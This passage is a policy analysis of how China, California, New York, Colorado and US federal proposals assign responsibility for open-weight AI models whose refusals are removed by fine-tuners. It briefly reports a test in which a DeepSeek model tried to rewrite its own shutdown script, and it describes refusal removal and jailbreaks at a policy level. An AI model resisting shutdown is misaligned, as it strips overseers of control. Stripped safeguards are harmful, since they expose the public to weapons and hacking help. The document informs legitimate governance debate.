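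Chinese cybersecurity bodies published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It deals with the subject more directly, warning that flaws in a foundation model can pass into models built on it. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalties of its own for developers that disregard it.

The Chinese government could stop open releases, so Webster concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investors and prestige abroad, and in July 2026 Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness" while asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to stop open releases, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach a large audience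 in China undetected. He thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

Two months after Webster wrote, the government proposed export controls that fit this expectation. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology (2026) published a draft in *Announcement No. 48* that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. In a published interview, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Technology that uses AI to help find software flaws would be restricted, so exporters would need a licence. The spokesperson justified the controls by saying that such technologies could be used against critical infrastructure or obtained by hostile groups.

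The draft is lenient towards open releases. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not cover weights that anyone can already download. Open-sourcing a listed technology for the first time would count as an export that needs a licence, but the spokesperson promised that licences would be automatic, with permission following almost as soon as a developer reports the export. Automatic licences would presumably not apply to technology on the prohibited list, so the official definition of malicious code generation matters to developers of models with strong hacking capabilities.

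The announcement already requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first with the commerce ministry. This duty began on 16 October and lasts until the revised list takes effect. It covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which might include publishing a model's weights under a licence open to anyone. A developer could reply that the controls exclude products made with a listed technology, and that a trained model is such a product. The registration must state the exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. A developer can't state several of these for a file that anyone may download, and none shows whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

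Some developers are setting stricter conditions for themselves. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires one approval for using a model online and another for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. About a week earlier, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. That result supports a separate approval for weights, which come without the filters. But DeepSeek can change its own policy, and the policy does not bind a fine-tuner who alters the model after release.

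## US states: California's derivative rule and the laws that followed

Chinese regulators hold the company that offers a model to the public responsible. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have kept the company that trained a very large model responsible for copies that others had altered, including copies that had lost their refusals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California and New York have since enacted laws on the same class of models, but neither makes the original developer responsible for altered copies.

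### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to a "covered model", one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing power. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that compute, so the bill was aimed at models that companies had yet to build.

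Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer, with all of a developer's duties. If the fine-tuning did not meet both thresholds, the result was a "covered model derivative". The original developer stayed responsible for it, and the fine-tuner had no obligations, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms.

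Someone who only wanted to remove refusals would have fallen far below both thresholds. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 cost about $4,400, less than a two-thousandth of the dollar threshold, and used about 1/7,500 of the compute threshold. The legislators had such changes in mind, because their list of post-training modifications includes "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model".

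The final wording appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, a $4,400 fine-tune would have produced neither a derivative nor a new covered model. A copy with directly edited weights would still have been a derivative, under a separate clause on modifications unrelated to fine-tuning. The June version had no cost condition, so legislators probably copied the condition into the wrong clause when they added it in August. A court might have read the clause as its sponsors intended, but an original developer could have argued for the literal reading.

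### How the line moved through the drafts

The first versions of SB 1047 set no limit on how much a fine-tuner could change a model before the original developer's responsibility ended. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March draft required a developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities to take reasonable measures against harm from derivatives and to place reasonable requirements on the people who made those derivatives. The California Legislature's draft of 16 April defined a derivative as any modified or unmodified copy of a model, or a combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition.

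If a company had downloaded a covered model and trained it for longer than the original developer had, the result would still have been a derivative. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explained that all the requirements for a derivative fell on the original developer, so a laboratory could have been responsible for a model that was mostly someone else's work.

By June, the bill limited derivatives to models fine-tuned with no more than 25% of the original training compute. The original developer had to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had crossed that limit. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this a big improvement. He thought a developer that had done most of the work should still bear the consequences.

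The Assembly committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which a state body could update from 2027. This changed little for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, since a quarter of the original compute would have been 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the fixed figure was only 3% of the original, so a fine-tuner would have become responsible after much less fine-tuning. The European Commission later did the reverse, replacing a fixed threshold with a relative one.

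The bill had exempted derivatives from most of its requirements without specifying that someone else had to own them, so a developer could have copied its own model to another machine and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee also closed this loophole, rewriting the duties to apply to both covered models and their derivatives.

The last major changes came in August. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Legislators added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. They also made clear that only a fine-tuner's own work counted toward the threshold. Otherwise, someone who downloaded a model that others had already fine-tuned might have crossed the threshold unknowingly. Calvin expected courts to deal with people who split a large job between them to avoid it.

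### What reasonable care required

SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law, which means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It did not make the developer liable for everything a modified copy did. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which suggests a promise about the result.

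Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers created by later modifications. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place for the model and its derivatives. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

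Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attack on the medical clinic in the invented case would almost certainly have been too small to qualify.

Suppose instead that a group downloaded a covered model, removed its refusals and used it to make a biological weapon that killed hundreds of people. California's attorney general, who would have enforced the law, would have had to show that the model's release caused or materially enabled the harm, not just that the group used the model. The section-by-section summary suggests that judges would often have asked whether the group could have caused the harm without the model. Information would not have counted if an ordinary person could reasonably have found it from a source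 other than a covered model.

The attorney general would also have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar companies, whether the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that published weights and relied on refusals alone would have had a weak defence, because it was foreseeable that someone would remove them. Its defence would have been much stronger if it had filtered its training data, or had tested a copy without refusals and found little danger.

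A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on compute would have faced up to $20 million for a first violation. The attorney general could also have sought damages. The bill would have voided any licence term that waived this liability or shifted it to users.

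Some of the developer's duties applied only to models it controlled. It did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's machines or report incidents involving derivatives it did not control.

### Whether the original developer should answer for strangers

The argument for the rule is that only the original developer can reduce the danger before anyone else has the weights. If any modification ended its responsibility, a developer could satisfy the law by adding refusals it knew others would remove. Mowshowitz argues that this would amount to having no rules for open models, since developers can easily add precautions that are trivial to undo.

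Opponents replied that the developer could not do what the bill required. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, shared some of this doubt about the version it examined in June. It noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to an unconfirmed leak, while OpenAI's advice was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. The original developer would have had to keep a model safe through fine-tuning runs that used almost a third of the original compute, when a tiny fraction of that was enough to change it. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. The bill was later changed to require reasonable care, which answered part of this objection because a developer could have met that standard even if a fine-tuner defeated its safeguards.

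The main argument against the rule is that it would have discouraged companies from publishing weights. The California Chamber of Commerce, in comments the committee quoted, argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, and objected to holding developers liable for uses they could neither foresee nor block. A company's lawyers would have had to predict how a court would judge "reasonable care" after a catastrophe, when almost any precaution looks inadequate. Keeping the weights private would have been the safest legal choice, even for a model that might never have hurt anyone.

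Supporters could answer that the bill exempted nearly all open models, since its threshold was $100 million of compute, and that it held a developer liable only for disasters its model had materially enabled. They thought a developer *should* keep the weights private if no reasonable precaution would make releasing them acceptably safe.

That answer is convincing for a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested with its refusals removed before release. It is less convincing for a model with strong hacking skills, which are harder to filter out. The bill might well have stopped some releases of such models, but nobody has evidence to show whether that would have been beneficial.

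The rule's other weakness is that it would have imposed no duties on the fine-tuner. Someone who deliberately removed the refusals from a covered model and published the result would not even have had to label it under the bill. Other laws might have applied to that person, but SB 1047 would have made only the original developer responsible for preventing the harm.

In the part of his veto message quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI. He objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose report shaped the next bill.

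### SB 53: a safety plan the developer writes for itself

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to *Explainer Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning compute counts toward this total, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as cumulative across the initial training and later modifications. A fine-tuner might therefore worry that even a small change to a frontier model would make them a frontier developer, because the original training had already passed the threshold.

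The definition of a developer appears to rule this out, because it requires that the *person* has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 becomes a frontier developer, but an outsider who uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune somebody else's model does not. Even someone who spends $10 million on fine-tuning, and would have become a developer under SB 1047, usually falls outside the definition, since the computing threshold for fine-tuners has more than tripled.

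Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report. Making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it, so these duties apply to open-weight releases.

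The law does not expressly require a developer to test a copy of its model with the refusals removed, or to prevent anyone from making one. Arguably, a large developer's framework should still address the risk of such copies. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that deploying a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It is foreseeable that someone will remove a model's refusals, and doing so makes that help easier to get. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. If it promises to test without refusals, it must keep that promise, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

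The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include *unauthorised* modifications of a frontier model's weights that result in death or injury. That category would not apply to a fine-tuner who removes refusals from a model released under the MIT licence, because the licence permits modification. The July 2025 draft covered unauthorised modifications even if nobody was hurt.

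Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a modified copy could cause such harm. But the duty covers incidents "pertaining to" the developer's own frontier models, and the law does not specify whether a version altered by a third party still counts as one.

Legislators also narrowed the bill before it passed by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025. The enacted law acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

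### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill used thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, but the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

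The New York State Assembly's (2026) amending bill also repeats California's definition of a frontier developer, so a small fine-tuner again has no duties under it. The original developer must report incidents faster, within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that one has occurred. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer for violations such as not reporting an incident or not following its own framework, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

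Hochul's statement on signing the original bill, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allowed a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party" to describe the limits of its knowledge. This implies that Hochul expected developers to report some incidents involving other people's versions. But the amending bill does not contain that sentence, so the statement is only weak evidence of what the law requires. The new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could settle whether developers must report such incidents.

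The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. After an attack that used a modified copy of its model, the developer could argue that the fine-tuner was responsible. The developer could still be held liable, but the provision differs in spirit from SB 1047, which barred developers from shifting their liability onto users by contract.

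| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuner becomes a developer after using | 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing over $10 million | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Original developer's duty over strangers' modified copies | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None stated | None stated |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
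| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The enacted laws make large developers' plans public, and regulators can penalise developers that break those plans. Under SB 1047, a court could also have ruled that a plan was too weak to deal with the foreseeable removal of a model's refusals. People harmed by a modified model can still sue under ordinary liability law, which California's AB 316 has since adjusted for AI. Congress could override some or all of the state rules.

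Neither enacted law would apply to anyone in the invented case if the laboratory's model were the 70-billion-weight one in the EU example, because that model's training compute was less than a hundredth of the frontier threshold.

### Colorado's modification test

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 classified modifications by their effect rather than by the computing power used. As enacted, the law covered high-risk systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. A developer was anyone doing business in Colorado who built such a system or made an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system. The modification had to be deliberate and create a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment of a protected group.

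Only the change to the model had to be deliberate. If a bank fine-tuned a loan-screening model on its old lending decisions and foreseeably made it biased against older applicants, the bank could become a developer without intending the bias, regardless of how much training it did. It would then have to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination.

The same bank would not become a developer if its customer service chatbot started answering questions about nerve agents, because that new danger is not one of discrimination. The programmer who removed a model's refusals about hacking would not become a developer either, for the same reason.

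In 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed the start of its 2024 law from February to June 2026 and continued to debate a narrower replacement. The 2024 wording is therefore an example of a test based on effects, but not a reliable guide to Colorado's current law. A legislature could write a similar test for catastrophic risks. It would cover refusal removals that use too little compute to reach any compute threshold, but honest fine-tuners would have to test their models to learn whether it applied.

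## US federal proposals

No federal statute requires developers to put safeguards in AI models or forbids fine-tuners from removing them. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses an altered model to commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted in June 2026 that members of Congress had introduced many AI bills but made little progress towards enacting them.

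### The voluntary review

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion article by two members of Congress, puts the review period at 30 days.

The testing framework that followed in August reportedly leaves out open-weight models, though the public evidence is indirect. A Tech Policy Press commentary from that month argues that the government's risk review should apply to open-weight models, which implies that it did not.

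One objection to reviewing open-weight models is that testing the original reveals little about the version criminals will use, because anyone can remove the refusals. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. Tech Policy Press replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the refusals themselves before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

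The government can still download and test an open model outside the framework after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3, but a bad result can no longer delay the release.

### Where the bills stand

Members of Congress and one AI company have proposed binding rules. None had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Form | Became public | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 4 June 2026 | One part became the FRONTIER Act |
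| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced bill | 23 July 2026 | Pending in House committees in September |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Draft under negotiation | 11 September 2026 | No published text in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal to lawmakers | 16 October 2026 (leaked) | Anthropic promised revisions |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | 19 November 2026 | Sponsors still writing the bill |

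Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join him. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft would also require large developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026).

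The FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists both representatives among the bill's five sponsors. The bill's wording matters most for fine-tuning because it is the version formally before Congress.

### Who is a developer under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to "frontier developers", meaning entities that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. As in California, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer.

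The FRONTIER Act is less clear than California's SB 53 about whether an outsider can become a developer by fine-tuning. SB 53's test is how much computing power the *person* has used. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether the entity trained a frontier model using enough computing power, and it counts the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out. A regulator could therefore argue that someone who spends $4,400 removing a frontier model's refusals becomes a frontier developer, because the modified model's total includes all the computing power the original developer used.

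The more natural reading is that the entity must itself have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The programmer in the invented case would then have no duties, as under SB 53. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A fine-tuner who wrongly assumes these duties don't apply could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

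Larger developers have further duties, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A *large* frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and an outside auditor must check every year that it does so. A *very large* developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

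### Releasing weights as a substantial modification

The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples include releasing a model's weights and enabling a new way to fine-tune it. The phrase has a different meaning in EU law, where a company that makes a substantial modification can become a new provider.

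Under the bill, a company that already sells access to a closed model would have to publish a new transparency report by the time it released the weights or opened a fine-tuning service. The bill therefore has no exemption for open weights, and the developer would have to reassess the risks when outsiders become able to remove the model's refusals.

A developer could try to avoid the duty by arguing that its release did not require a new assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, and could prevent this argument by including every release of weights in them.

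A small developer's report may also reveal little. It must describe any risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but only large frontier developers need a framework. A smaller company could publish the weights of a frontier model with a report that covers the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions but does not assess what happens when someone removes the model's refusals.

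### Responsibility for other people's copies

The FRONTIER Act deals with modified copies of a model indirectly, through its definition of catastrophic risk, and has no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative". The definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that deploying a model will materially contribute to harm on the same scale as in SB 53. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping someone develop a biological or cyber weapon. As in SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, so the definition can cover the foreseeable removal of a model's refusals.

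The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer could point to a textbook that contains the same dangerous advice, but not to another company's open-weight model. This would weaken a common argument for open releases, that a new model adds little danger beyond existing open models. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss with existing open models partly to show this. Such a comparison might still help show that a model did not materially contribute to a harm.

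For a very large developer, the verification organisation would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months, and its work would cover risks from releasing models to third parties. This check is stricter than the one in SB 53, which lets developers choose their own standard of acceptable risk.

Many companies that publish weights may escape that check. A start-up with revenue far below $5 billion could still raise enough money to train a frontier model. It would be a large developer at most, and its auditor would check whether it had followed its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough.

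The bill also forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression in their transparency reports. If a company's own tests showed that its model's refusals could be removed in an afternoon, it would risk violating this rule by describing them as a durable barrier in weights that anyone could download.

The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rule could place a heavier burden on developers whose licences forbid removing a model's refusals. Developers must report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires a report even if the modification causes no death or injury. The rule is probably aimed at intruders, but read literally it could also cover a fine-tuner who removes refusals in breach of a licence. A developer that forbade this might then have to report every copy it found with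 refusals removed, while one that used the MIT licence would not, because it would have authorised the change.

The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would presumably also prevent California from reviving SB 1047's derivative rule. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters defended uniform federal standards as better than "a fifty-state patchwork". Trahan has proposed a separate bill on lawsuits against developers, the CLAIM Act, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

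### The Senate's duty of care

Three senators are negotiating a bill that would go further than the FRONTIER Act's reports and audits. They are Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people with knowledge of the talks.

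Developers would have a duty of care, which the aides described as designing products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

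The power to block a release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. But the draft would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. If the final text defined "most advanced" relative to the leading closed models, an open-weight model a few months behind them might fall outside the law, even if it would be dangerous once it stopped refusing harmful requests.

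It is unclear from Stan's account whether a fine-tuner would count as a new developer, or whether a version altered by a third party would still count as the original company's product. A duty to *design* for safety could reasonably include planning for the foreseeable removal of refusals, as the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 did. It would be harder to read that duty as making the company responsible for everything a fine-tuner later does.

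### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the company's policy proposals into legal language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices and that it left out some of what the company would eventually like to see in law.

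Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices. But Hashim points out that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the danger would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

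A court process protects developers from an arbitrary or vindictive official, but it suits closed models better than open ones. A judge can still have a closed model switched off after three weeks of hearings, whereas a ruling comes too late if the developer has published the weights during that time. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a state could not act in the meantime.

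Hashim criticizes the draft on auditors, courts and state powers, but does not mention any rule on fine-tuners or modified copies. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security better than the FRONTIER Act's. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic would revise the text. Cimino had conceded that the language on overriding state law was not precise enough.

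### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

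Some critics say the plan would make laboratories liable for versions of their models that other people later fine-tune. The sponsors' announcement mentions penalties for violations but not whose modifications could lead to them, so it neither confirms nor rebuts this claim. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the bill's wording.

The critics' claim could describe either of two rules. One would penalise a laboratory for failing to consider, before release, that someone would remove a model's refusals, which would resemble the EU's safety duties for systemic-risk models. The other would make the laboratory pay whenever a modified copy caused harm, however careful the laboratory had been. That would go further than SB 1047, which required only reasonable care.

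The SAFE AI Act also differs from the other proposals in how it treats the states. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules. California, for example, could pass a rule like SB 1047's on derivatives even if the federal law did not cover modified copies.

### A safe harbour for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government to encourage open releases. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published on 23 October 2026, proposes giving the leading AI laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. In return, the laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule.

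The laboratories want to share information about security threats and about rivals who copy their models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring such legitimate cooperation. The Manhattan Institute would make that protection conditional, because it thinks too many developers now depend on Chinese models. American companies release open weights irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around the releases.

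Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. This condition would mean little unless the evaluators tested a copy of the model with its refusals removed. A release schedule would also create pressure to approve models on time, although a predictable date might help evaluators and defenders prepare.

The antitrust safe harbour would not decide who is responsible for a modified copy of a model. A laboratory could still face a negligence claim if someone carried out an attack using a copy of its model with the safeguards removed. The safe harbour would also place no duty on the fine-tuner, who is not a party to the arrangement.

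The trade faces opposition. The Trump administration has called the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, though it was responding to a much broader request, for an exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The laboratories may also dislike their side of the trade. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a better one.

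Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a safety objection from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that developers cannot revoke access or update safeguards once a model's weights are released. Trump's adviser David Sacks and other critics reply that rules based on this argument could protect the largest companies from competition.

An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August supports open weights but concedes part of Amodei's argument, that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

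### Developers outside American reach

These duties would be easiest to enforce against a company with offices, customers and assets in the United States. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies that may have none.

The FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" and does not expressly exclude foreign developers, so it arguably applies to a Chinese company that offers its weights to Americans. But the government would first have to show that the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and developers often keep their training compute secret. If the government won a penalty in an American court, a company with no American property could ignore the judgment, because courts in one country do not usually enforce fines imposed by another.

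A federal court would have power over an American who removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and posted the result. But on the natural reading of the FRONTIER Act, that person would have broken no duty, because they used so little computing power. The bill could therefore apply on paper to the model's Chinese developer, against whom the government cannot enforce it, but not to the American fine-tuner.

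Stricter duties on American developers might make this worse if businesses responded by building on Chinese models instead. That risk is one argument for rules that also cover fine-tuners, hosts or deployers in the United States. Lawfare reports that the options under debate already include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models.

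### What export controls can do

Export controls let the government require a licence before certain goods or technology go to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

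According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used for training. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a method of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware.

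Officials could in principle use the same power before an American company publishes a model's weights, since anyone abroad could download them. If new releases required a licence, the government could test a copy that no longer refuses requests and keep the weights private if that copy proved too dangerous. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, a 2025 plan for controlling AI exports, did not cover open-source AI, according to an article in Just Security. The Trump administration abandoned that framework in May 2025.

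Export controls can do much less about weights that are already public. They cannot retrieve copies from foreign computers or stop people abroad from fine-tuning them. They also cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it trained in China, because nothing leaves the United States. The government can limit that developer's access to American chips and chip-making equipment, which may delay its next model but does not affect the current model's safeguards. According to another Just Security article, controls can gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when open releases and communities of fine-tuners spread the technology around the world.

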